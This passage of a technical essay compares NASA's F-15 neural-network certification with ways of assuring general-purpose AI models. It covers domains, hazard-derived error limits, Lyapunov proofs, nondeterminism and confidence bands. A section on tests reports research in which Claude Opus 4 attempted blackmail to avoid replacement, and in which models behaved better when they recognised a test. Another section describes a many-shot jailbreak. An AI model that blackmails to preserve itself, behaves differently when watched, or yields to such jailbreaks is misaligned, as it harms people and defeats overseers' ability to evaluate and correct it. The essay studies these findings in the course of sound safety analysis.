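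*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) describes this mismatch as a general problem. Engineers can set limits for the whole system, such as position or weather, or for the network's input, such as brightness and contrast, and the two sets of limits don't always match. Engineers can translate one set into the other, for example by calculating where the runway should appear in the image from a given position. But Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often choose machine learning precisely because they can't fully specify the operating conditions.

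Input clipping has no equivalent here because software can't replace a foggy image with the nearest permitted one. The system has to detect that it has left its domain and stop relying on the network. Engineers can still produce a reference output, however. If they know the aircraft's position and the surveyed positions of the runway's corners, they can calculate where those corners should appear in the image. After correcting the coordinates, Bougacha and colleagues could label all the images from one source automatically in a few minutes.

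### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts usually write the operational design domain before development begins. This is difficult when conditions depend on one another in ways nobody can describe in advance. In January 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center proposed working backwards from recorded data instead. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the domain as follows:

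1. They collect records of operating conditions, remove duplicates and set some records aside.
2. They give each remaining record a bell-shaped score, which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. They combine the scores for any new condition x using α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ), where each αᵢ is the score from one record. Two records that each give 0.5 produce a combined score of 0.75.
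4. If they have examples of conditions known to be outside the domain, they narrow the nearby bell curves until those examples score below a fixed limit.
5. They use the records set aside in step 1 to choose the score at which a condition counts as inside. For example, they can set it to exclude no more than about 10% of future conditions like those recorded.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial domains, including a ring, a banana shape, two separate blobs and a region with five variables. They then tested it on the vertical and horizontal versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. They already knew the correct domain for both versions, so they could check the result on a million new states for each.

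More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the domain. Accepting every state would have given 79% for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. But with the 10% setting, the method accepted only 59% of the valid vertical states and 46% of the valid horizontal ones. The recorded data did not cover large parts of either domain, and the 10% limit applies only to conditions that resemble the records.

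The method's main advantage is that it can leave holes where there are no records. A simpler approach draws the tightest convex shape around all the records, like a rubber band around pins. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical system's data, the convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once it had examples of points to exclude.

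These tests used a handful of measured variables, not images, so they do not solve the problem of worn paint. Christensen and colleagues also acknowledge the more basic limitation that the method finds where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. It would include a dangerous condition if pilots often flew in it, and leave out a safe one that never occurred in the records. Engineers can use the result to find conditions their own list missed, but they still have to judge which ones belong on it.

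### From a hazard to an error limit

On the F-15, engineers worked out the permitted error from the aircraft's handling. For a learned component in a modern aircraft, they can start from the hazard it is meant to prevent. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an emergency braking system. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew if they are about to enter a restricted area. The calculation has six steps:

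1. **Rate the hazard.** A missing warning counts as minor, because pilots are already watching for signs. The limit for minor failures is one per 1,000 flight hours.
2. **Divide the allowance.** Other parts of the system can fail too, so the sign detector gets a share. It may miss a sign in no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.
3. **Count the chances.** The detector has to find the sign from up to 85 metres away. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 66 of those metres. That leaves about 1.2 seconds, in which the detector processes 12 images.
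4. **Choose a voting rule.** The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of the 12 images, so the warning fails if the detector misses it in seven or more.
5. **Calculate the permitted miss rate.** If each image is missed with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seven or more misses is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. This reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings the chance of failure down to about 5 in 100,000.
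6. **Size the test.** Pai allows the measured miss rate to differ from the true one by 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. For a 99.9% chance of staying within that margin, Hoeffding's inequality requires at least 26,393 independent samples.

A detector that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. The allowed miss rate depends on how it is calculated, though. An earlier analysis of the same braking system required only five detections out of 12 and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19, while Pai's formula allows about 0.177 under the same rule.

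The assumption of independence matters more. Glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the rest, as with the runway detector's video frames. In the extreme case, where the detector misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image means the warning fails for 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that engineers may assume independence to set the requirements, as long as they don't assume it to show that the detector meets them. To show that, they would have to test the detector on realistic image sequences, including a test against the original limit of 2 in 10,000. Showing that the detector meets this limit with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign and no failures, so testing single images can't replace testing whole encounters.

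The example also covers only missed signs. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign. Despite these limits, the derivation gives engineers a method for tracing each number back to a consequence for the aircraft. That was the most useful feature of the F-15's tolerance, although the F-15's tests themselves don't transfer.

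### Why a general-purpose model has no envelope

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition, even if training it took ten times the computation that the guidelines use as a rough threshold. A model belongs to this class because nobody has narrowed it to one task, so a complete list of its intended uses would contradict the definition.

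The list is missing, and many of the tasks also have no reference output. A program can check an arithmetic answer, but two good summaries of an accident report may share hardly any sentences, and a 15% error has no meaning for either. Human graders can score summaries against a list of requirements, but they will sometimes disagree.

The user can also change the task. Suppose an airline gives its mechanics a chat window to a model that sorts maintenance reports. A mechanic can ask the same model whether a cracked bracket can wait until Friday. The F-15's software could reset an input of Mach 1.8 to the nearest permitted value, Mach 1.6, but the mechanic's question has no nearest permitted version to replace it with.

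A model's developer can't start Pai's method either, because it begins by rating the severity of a failure. The developer doesn't know whether a wrong sentence about a bracket will end up in a training exercise, where it could be harmless, or in a repair record, where it could be dangerous.

So neither the flight envelope nor its purpose carries over to the model as a whole. People who want assurance have proposed three substitutes, each of which omits a different part of the original specification.

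### Approving one use at a time

The first substitute is to certify a deployment instead of the model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending operational design domains to general models that handle text and images, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. It criticises audits that measure a system's general properties without considering where people will use it.

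Limiting a model to a narrow use can restore a reference output to check it against. The 2026 text-to-SQL audit could compare a model's verdicts with those of human graders because the model had only one job, judging database queries. The result would not help someone who wanted to use the same model to summarise accident reports.

Keeping a model within its role is harder than measuring whether it stays there. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave language models specific roles and tested whether they accepted requests within the role and refused those outside it. Every model tested was unreliable. Adding short reminders to the prompt made the models refuse off-topic requests substantially more often, without retraining. Newer models may do better, but a model may still not follow an instruction to stay on topic, whereas the F-15's limits were set in ordinary code that ran before the network did.

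The airline can get closer to the F-15's approach by restricting the system around the model. If the software discards any output other than one of 20 category names, a question about a bracket can produce a wrong category but never advice about the repair. This resembles the output clipping that Mackall and colleagues proposed. The restriction works because sorting needs only 20 possible answers, and the airline would lose this protection if it also wanted a written explanation.

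Even when a deployment has been well tested, a general-purpose model may not have been the right choice. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that no model can be safe in isolation, because hazards come from the whole system, including its users and surroundings. It calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron" and suggests that simpler, more specialised models will suit many safety-critical uses better. In 2005, Jacklin and colleagues similarly warned against using a learning system where a table of gains would do. For sorting reports into 20 categories, a small classifier trained on the airline's own records might be easier to assess. But it would need enough labelled reports, and a general-purpose model might handle unusual wording better.

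### Listing what must never happen

When nobody can define the correct output, engineers can sometimes define unacceptable outcomes instead. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues for this approach in operational tasks such as scheduling and allocating scarce resources. In these tasks, an answer is correct if it satisfies the safety and feasibility conditions, regardless of how plausible it sounds. Those conditions must hold at every step. A maintenance plan that ends with every aircraft repaired is still unacceptable if one of them flew with an open fault in the meantime.

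The F-15 specification already contained requirements of this kind. It required adequate stability margins, which ruled out dangerous behaviour without specifying the value of any single coefficient. The F-15 engineers checked these requirements in addition to the reference outputs, but for an open-ended task, such requirements may be the only thing to check.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. It proposes symbolic guardrails, which are explicit rules that do not depend on the model's judgement. Suppose an airline's agent can update maintenance records. Ordinary code could check each attempted update and block any that releases an aircraft for flight without an engineer's signature. Engineers can test that rule like any other software, whatever the model was asked to do.

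The proposal is for agents with a specific domain and is much harder to extend to general ones. An agent that can run commands, edit files and use the internet has many ways to reach the same outcome. It might change the record through a different program, or write a script that does so later. The rule gives a guarantee only if every change to the record is checked against it. The forbidden outcome must also be defined in terms a program can check, which is possible for "no release without a signature" but not for "no misleading advice".

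Avoiding every forbidden outcome also does not show that the system is useful, since an agent that never updates a record would break no rules. The airline would still need reference outputs or human graders to measure how well the agent did its job.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The third substitute applies to the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. A developer identifies an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping an inexperienced person make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for that ability, and tests the model against it. If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't rule this out, the developer adds safeguards or withholds the model.

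This approach deals with generality more directly than the other two. If a model really can't help with a biological weapon, it can't do so in any deployment or in answer to any prompt, so the developer doesn't need to predict every use to rule out such help.

It is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. A poor result may mean only that testers chose weak prompts or gave the model the wrong tools, and a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may perform below its ability when tested. Engineers could compare a network's output for an aerodynamic coefficient with a known value, but no database lists what a general-purpose model can do.

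Tests can also become too easy. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests for the ability to automate AI research, so the tests could no longer help to show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Their view is useful evidence because they knew the work and the model well. But they were judging their employer's model, and an outside reviewer could not repeat their judgement the way an engineer could recheck an error of 15%.

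A threshold covers only the hazards the developer has named. Tests for help with weapons, hacking and automated research don't measure whether the model puts a maintenance report in the right category or gives sound advice about a cracked bracket.

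## What is lost without stable physics and fixed behaviour?

A test result is useful only if the system later behaves as it did in the test. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, listed this among the main concerns in certifying aircraft software. NASA had reason to expect such consistency from the F-15's pre-trained network because the aircraft followed known, unchanging equations of motion and the network's weights were fixed. The online-learning networks did not have fixed weights, so engineers hoped to use the equations to prove that learning would stay under control.

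### An argument from energy

The proof Mackall and colleagues had in mind dates from 1892 and is named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Engineers look for a function V of the system's state that behaves like the energy of a marble in a bowl. If friction always drains energy, the marble can't climb out, whatever path it takes. Mackall and colleagues told reviewers to check five properties of V. It must be smooth, equal zero at the desired state, be positive everywhere else, grow without limit far away, and decrease at every step until the system reaches the desired state.

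One variable is enough to show how the argument works. Let e be the error in an aircraft's pitch rate. The controller shrinks the error at a rate k, while gusts push it by an unknown amount d that never exceeds D:

ė = −ke + d

Here ė is the rate at which e changes. The function V = ½e² changes at the rate eė = −ke² + ed, which is at most −|e|(k|e| − D). This is negative whenever |e| is larger than D/k, so a larger error shrinks toward that limit, and an error within the limit can't grow past it. With k = 2 per second and D = 0.1 degrees per second squared, the limit is 0.05 degrees per second. An error of 1 degree per second falls to 0.06 within about 2.3 seconds.

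Jacklin and colleagues warned in 2005 that, for a learning system, the theory shows only that the error has some limit, not how large the limit is or how long it takes to reach. In the example, both numbers came from k and D. Jacklin added in slides the following year that engineers can't calculate the largest error without the real, detailed dynamics of the system. Engineers don't know those dynamics after damage. If a jammed tail halves k, the limit doubles.

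Learning adds a further difficulty. Suppose damage adds an effect w\*x to the error's rate of change, where x is a measured signal and w\* is unknown. A network with a single weight w cancels part of this effect, leaving ė = −ke + (w\* − w)x, and learns by the rule ẇ = gex, where g sets the speed of learning. Take V = ½e² + (w\* − w)²/(2g). The terms containing w cancel, so V changes at the rate −ke². V never rises, so the error and the weight both stay bounded. But V stops falling whenever the error is zero, even if the weight is still wrong. V therefore fails the last of the five checks, and the argument doesn't show that the weight ever settles on the right value.

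### Certificates for learned controllers

Finding a Lyapunov function V is usually the hard part of proving stability, and there is no general method for it. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-variable system that is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Failing to find a function of one kind is therefore no evidence that a system is unstable.

Researchers now often train a second neural network to serve as V and then try to prove that it has the required properties. The method of Yarbrough and colleagues uses the shape of a ReLU network, which divides the space of possible states into flat-sided regions:

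1. The tool finds every region. Inside each one, V is a linear function plus a constant.
2. It checks V at the corners. A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, so if V is positive at all of them, it is positive throughout the region.
3. It combines V's slope, which is constant within the region, with the equations of motion, and tries to prove that V falls everywhere in the region.
4. If a check fails, the state at which it failed becomes a new training example, and the process starts again.

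In one example, a candidate network with eight neurons produces 16 regions, ten of which contain violations. Yarbrough and colleagues report that their tool lists the regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and that this helped prove the stability of systems that other verifiers could not handle. They also proved that checking such a function is co-NP-complete, so it is as hard in the worst case as other exact verification.

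The systems in this research are small. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, tested their method on six simulated systems, including an inverted pendulum, a robot arm and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The pendulum has two state variables and the quadrotor has six. Checking every cell of a grid with 100 steps per variable would mean 10,000 cells for the pendulum and a trillion for the quadrotor. Verification tools avoid most of that checking by ruling out large blocks of states at once, but the amount of computation still rises steeply with each added variable.

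Wei and colleagues also derive two explicit limits that were missing in 2005, one on the final error and one on the time needed to reach it. Both hold even with disturbances. To use them, engineers must know the equations of motion and the largest possible disturbance in every state.

Other recent work has similar limits. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive by design, which leaves less to prove, and certifies controllers for a pendulum and a path-tracking system with known dynamics. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) designs a controller from data and verifies it for a levitated iron ball with three state variables. That controller worked over a larger region than the proof covered.

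Some engineers need to show only that a system never enters a forbidden region, not that it settles down. They use a barrier function to mark the edge of the safe region, then prove that the system never crosses it. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) verified much larger networks than earlier tools based on logical solvers could.

A proof about a machine is only as reliable as the model of the machine it uses. Kaulen and colleagues describe a quadrotor problem that one of the competitors, the α,β-CROWN team, proposed for the 2025 verification contest. The problem models the quadrotor with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. A proof applies only to that approximation, so someone still has to measure how far it differs from a real quadrotor.

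The Lyapunov method still works for a deep network that controls a machine with known equations and a few measured variables, such as angles and speeds, and the tools are now better than those NASA had. A controller that uses camera images is much harder to verify, because the equations would also have to describe how the scenery looks from every position and in every light.

### When the plant is people and software

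Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, which on the F-15 was the aircraft. For a language-model agent that orders parts and schedules repairs for an airline, the plant includes mechanics, suppliers, other companies' software and whatever the agent reads on the internet.

A Lyapunov proof needs a set of variables that completely describes the controlled system. For an agent that deals with suppliers for an airline's maintenance department, those variables would have to include what the suppliers know and intend. The proof also needs a rule for how the variables change, but suppliers may change their behaviour, for example by raising prices after noticing that the agent always accepts the first quote. Finally, the proof needs a desired state for the system to return to. For an aircraft this can be steady flight, but a maintenance department has no single state that counts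 as zero error.

More data would not fill these gaps. A statistical model of how suppliers replied last year might predict ordinary replies well, but a proof has to cover every possible reply, including one meant to mislead the agent.

Programmers have a simple counterpart to the Lyapunov function V for software. To prove that a program stops, they find a whole number that drops at every step and can't go below zero. For an agent limited to 50 actions, this number is how many actions it has left. This proves that the agent will stop, but it could still order the wrong part 50 times. For general-purpose models working in the open world, neither the Lyapunov method nor its aim applies, and engineers have to rely on limits to what the system can do.

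### A ladder of simulators

Even on the F-15, mathematical analysis covered only part of the problem. Jacklin and colleagues gave simulation a major role and ranked six kinds of simulator: a simple model on a desktop computer, a workstation model with nonlinear effects, a dedicated simulator, one with the actual flight computer, one connected to an aircraft on the ground, and a moving cockpit.

Each step up in testing could expose an error in the step below. The desktop model was linear, so doubling an input doubled the response. It therefore could not represent a stuck rudder, which pushes the aircraft to one side even when the pilot does nothing, but the workstation model could. Testing on the real flight computer mattered because computers differ in their numerical routines and error handling. Jacklin and colleagues therefore advised engineers to compare the simple models with the detailed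 ones before trusting the simple models' results.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues compared a simple model of the F-15's pitch response, with only a few parameters, to the full simulation. For the undamaged aircraft, the two matched closely, with a time delay of 0.005 seconds in the simple model. For a damaged aircraft with a fully trained network, the match was worse and the best-fitting delay was 0.026 seconds. The simple model was least accurate in the situation for which NASA had built the network, but the engineers could measure the error.

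They could also check their calculations against flight data. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth combined measurements of the aircraft with a mathematical model of its controller to predict how the whole system would respond to the pilot's stick. The prediction closely matched the response measured in flight.

Developers of language models also test in stages. They begin with single prompts, then use simulated customers and software tools, then let their own staff use the model, and finally release it to a few customers before everyone else. They usually can't say how much the results should differ from one stage to the next. The F-15's pitch network received only a few measurements and error signals, so a simulator was realistic enough if it got those numbers right. A language model receives a description of an entire situation,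 and details such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously well-timed email can reveal that the situation is a test.

### Models that recognise a test

In May 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use by asking them to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

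The researchers asked the question in that experiment, but models also raise it unprompted. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. That figure counts only what the model wrote, and a model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. This is why Anthropic's experiment in suppressing the related internal activity was informative.

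A model's belief about whether it is being tested can have a large effect on its behaviour. In June 2025 Anthropic placed models in a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and found compromising information about him. In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded the situation was a test.

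If another model behaved in the same way and identified 90% of its test scenarios as tests, its measured blackmail rate would be 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1%, or about 11%. That is about a fifth of the rate in the scenarios it took to be real. The comparison is limited because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not control what it concluded. Other differences between the runs may have affected both the conclusion and the behaviour.

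Training can make test results harder to interpret. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that such reasoning itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

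According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research had stopped its outside review of the model by February 2026 without giving a formal assessment. The model had mentioned being tested so often in early trials that Apollo expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

When a model can recognise tests, some of the evidence from them becomes less reliable than the rest. If a model answers a difficult chemistry question correctly, it has the knowledge whether or not it recognised the test. But if it behaves well, a reviewer also needs evidence that it would have done so without clues that it was being tested. Developers can come closer to such evidence by replaying real conversations to a new model, with personal details removed, and by comparing test results with what they observe after release. Replaying is harder for agents,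 because somebody has to simulate the effects of any new action the agent takes. The aim of NASA's ladder still applies to general-purpose models, but each level now needs a check that the model doesn't behave differently because it is on that level.

### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

Besides fixed weights, Mackall and colleagues relied on a second property that made the pre-trained F-15 network testable. Signals flowed only from input to output, so the output depended only on the present inputs. A tester who entered the same Mach number, altitude and angles would always get the same coefficient.

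A runway detector that processes each image separately has both properties, so NASA's reasoning still applies to it. A language model has fixed weights during use, but it generates text one token at a time and adds each token to the input for the next. The output therefore depends on the context, which is all the text the model is processing. Several parts of the surrounding system can change that text or how the model uses it.

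| What can change | Example | How a tester can hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the operator | The airline adds a new rule to the hidden prompt | Record the prompt with a version number |
| Earlier conversation | A mechanic has already corrected the model twice | Save the whole conversation and replay it |
| Stored memory | The system retrieves notes from last month | Copy the memory before the test, or switch it off |
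| Tools | A parts website shows a new price | Save the tool's replies and reuse them |
| Sampling | Software picks the next token partly at random | Always pick the most probable token |

The context can change a model's behaviour as well as supply facts. In April 2024 Cem Anil and colleagues filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. A handful of examples had little effect, but with hundreds, several leading models of the time answered a final harmful question they would otherwise have refused. The weights stayed the same throughout, and a test with only short prompts would have missed the problem.

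Researchers call this in-context learning, and it may resemble ordinary training. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that one simplified transformer layer, with suitable weights, can perform a step of gradient descent on examples in its prompt. Small transformers that they trained on simple regression problems arrived at much the same solution. It is less clear how far this applies to large language models, but it shows that a network with fixed weights can still carry out a learning procedure while it runs.

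### Same prompt, different answers

Models often give different answers to the same request even when they choose the most probable token every time, a setting that should make them repeatable. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

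The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. A graphics processor keeps more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last few. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can determine which one is chosen, and all the later text depends on that choice.

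The order changes because servers process many users' requests together, and the software divides up the work differently depending on the group's size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. He and colleagues rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order no longer depended on the group's size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26.

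Different hardware causes the same problem. In June 2025, Jiayi Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with random sampling switched off, varying the type and number of processors and the batch size. The model's accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. More precise arithmetic removed most of the variation but needed more memory and time. Yuan and colleagues reduced the extra memory by storing the weights in a lower-precision format and converting them only for the calculation.

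Repeatability helps engineers reproduce a fault and confirm a repair, but it doesn't make the answers right. A perfectly repeatable model can still give a different answer when a mechanic rewords the question.

### When the provider changes the model

NASA's check that no weight changed during loading requires access to the weights. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can compare the files, but a customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't and has to trust the provider's version label.

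In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the final version of their study, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had objected to an earlier draft, which tested only primes, arguing that the model's behaviour had changed but not its ability, since both versions mostly guessed. The distinction matters for judging progress in AI, but a business that had built a process around the March version would have had to retest that process either way.

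A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In August 2025 Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. The mistake affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Two other faults corrupted some outputs in the same period. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had not detected the decline users were reporting. Comparing weight files would not have detected it either, because the faults were in the software and settings around the model.

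Many providers offer dated model versions that they promise not to alter. These are better than a label that always points to the newest model, but providers eventually withdraw them. An airline that had checked 30,000 maintenance reports to show a low error rate would have to repeat the work for each replacement. If the task is narrow enough for an open-weight model, running it in-house on fixed software and hardware would restore much of what NASA meant by a pre-trained network.

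### The online-learning network as a precedent

A language model in use may therefore have more in common with the F-15's online-learning networks, even though its weights are fixed. Jacklin and colleagues saw difficulties with those networks' convergence and speed, and also with restarting the software in flight, which a pilot might have to do. Nobody could then recreate the starting conditions used in testing, so learning might give a different result each time. A language model that resumes a long task from stored notes has a similar problem.

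Bosworth's flight data illustrate this dependence on history. The pitch network updated its weights 80 times a second. To simulate failures, engineers moved the F-15's canards in a way that made the aircraft less stable. The pilot then flew a fixed series of manoeuvres, ending by moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed. With one of the larger simulated failures, learning improved the phase margin (the tolerance for extra lag) from 17 degrees to 46. But when the pilot repeated the last manoeuvre without resetting the network, the weights kept changing and one of them reached its limit.

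After the repeat, the aircraft followed the desired response more closely, but its margin against instability at high frequencies had shrunk. The network was reducing the error its designers had chosen and received no measurement of stability. Something similar can happen in long conversations with a language model, where each reply satisfies the user a little more while the advice gets worse. Bosworth also had to hold the network's weights at their average values to analyse most of the data, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. Testers simplify in the same way when they score a language model on isolated prompts.

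Jacklin and colleagues also noted that once a controller works well, its remaining errors are mostly sensor noise, and a system that keeps learning may start to learn the noise. They mentioned switching off learning from time to time as a remedy, but considered such fixes very hard to verify. Similarly, users of language models often start a fresh conversation when an old one has filled up with irrelevant material, and they seldom have better evidence for when to do this than engineers have for when to switch off learning.

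The comparison between the F-15 network and a language model has limits. The F-15 network followed a written learning rule, driven by an error that engineers could measure, and they could plot every weight against time. A language model has no comparable rule for what it takes from its context, and a single sentence can change its behaviour at once, so it makes little sense to ask how fast it converges. These changes also disappear with the context unless the system stores them in memory. Without such a rule, the Lyapunov methods that gave NASA some hope of a proof cannot be applied.

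The precedent is more useful for designing tests than for proving anything. Testers can run long sequences instead of single prompts, repeat a sequence without a reset, and record the whole context along with the answer. They also have an advantage over the F-15 team, which could not recreate the same gust for a second flight. If an airline saves the complete context of a failure, including the tools' replies, and runs the model on repeatable software, it can reproduce the failure exactly, then change one sentence at a time to find the cause.

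## Can a model report when it should not be trusted?

Replaying a failure helps engineers find its cause, but only after someone notices it. On the F-15, NASA wanted a warning while the network was running, so its engineers built software to calculate a confidence estimate, a continuously updated measure of how far the network's output could be from the correct value.

### From uncertain weights to an error bar

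Mackall and colleagues noted in 2002 that engineers can use the inverse of the Hessian to calculate confidence intervals for a network's outputs. Two years later, Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, described a tool that put such intervals around the output of the F-15's online-learning network. They took a Bayesian approach, of the kind that MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, had worked out for error bars on a network's weights and outputs. The standard calculation has five steps:

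1. **Treat the weights as uncertain.** Training produces one set of weights, but nearby sets fit the data almost as well. A normal distribution centred on the trained weights describes these alternatives.
2. **Find how tightly the data fix the weights.** This is the job of the Hessian, A. Where the error rises steeply, even a small change to the weights spoils the fit, so the data leave little room for doubt. The inverse, A⁻¹, gives the remaining uncertainty.
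3. **Find which weights matter now.** The gradient g lists how much the current output would change per unit change in each weight.
4. **Combine them.** The variance of the output is 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g, where 1/β is the variance of the noise in the training answers.
5. **Draw the band.** The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and 1.96 standard deviations on either side give a 95% interval.

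Nabney's Netlab, a software library from the same period, adds up the same two terms for a network with a linear output.

A model with two weights, y = w₁ + w₂x, shows how the formula behaves. Suppose its training data contain two points at x = −1 and two at x = 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, so β = 100. The gradient g is (1, x). Leaving out a small term that favours small weights, A is β times the sum of ggᵀ over the four points, which gives a matrix with 400 in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. The variance of the prediction at x is therefore 0.01 + (1 + x²)/400.

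| Input x | Variance from noise | Variance from the weights | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | ±0.22 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | ±0.24 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.065 | ±0.54 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.2525 | ±1.00 |

The band widens away from the training data, as it should, but this depends on the form of the network. If the second weight multiplied tanh(x) instead of x, the gradient would level off at (1, 1) and the band at x = 10 would be only ±0.25, hardly wider than at x = 1. The formula accounts only for uncertainty in the weights and assumes the rest of the design is correct.

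The second-generation F-15 network resembled this example. It passed its inputs through fixed functions, multiplied the results together and added up the products using adjustable weights. Some of the fixed functions also flattened out for large inputs.

Jacklin and colleagues counted it as a strength that the tool needed only two tuning parameters, which engineers could calculate from preliminary information about noise in the system and its measurements. One weakness they named was that the tool could not distinguish a local solution from the best one, because the curvature describes only the error surface near the current weights. A network stuck at a worse solution can therefore have a narrow band if the error rises steeply around it.

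### What happened when a surface jammed

Gupta and Schumann showed three simulated runs, each with a pilot command 1.5 seconds after the start. With an undamaged aircraft, the network made a small correction, and the band widened briefly before narrowing again. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at the moment of the command, at a different angle each time. Both times, the network's output had to be much larger and the band was much wider. In the worse case, where the aircraft was close to its stability limit, the output oscillated widely and confidence was very low.

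A later simulation by Gupta and colleagues also covered the recovery. The interval widened sharply after a canard failed but was much narrower on the pilot's later commands, which they took as a clear sign that the network was adapting to the failure. In Jacklin's 2006 slides, high confidence coincided with small control errors after a two-degree failure of the left stabilator.

In these runs the band moved in the right direction. To check the 95% figure, engineers would have to count how often the correct value fell inside the band across many runs and many kinds of damage. Even if that figure is accurate, the pitch network updates 80 times a second, so the correct value could fall outside the band four times a second on average. Those misses would probably come in clusters, since each update closely resembles the next.

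Jacklin and colleagues suggested using the confidence signal to start and stop learning, and thought a modified version might guarantee a maximum error for certification. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, in *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, wanted to send the information to whatever was planning the flight, which was the pilot on the F-15 but would be other software on an autonomous aircraft.

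### Watching the inputs

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop argued that inputs unlike the training data were an important source of errors. He proposed measuring how unusual each input was and trusting the network less on more unusual inputs. This measurement does not depend on the network's output.

*An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (Yerramalla, Liu and colleagues, 2004) describes tests of a novelty detector and monitors for unstable learning on a simulator of the F-15's control system. The detector transformed the known data, drew the smallest possible sphere around it, and classified anything outside the sphere as novel. Because of the transformation, the sphere could correspond to an irregular region of the original inputs. Engineers could build this boundary with few or no examples of failures, which was useful because nobody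 could list every way an aircraft might break.

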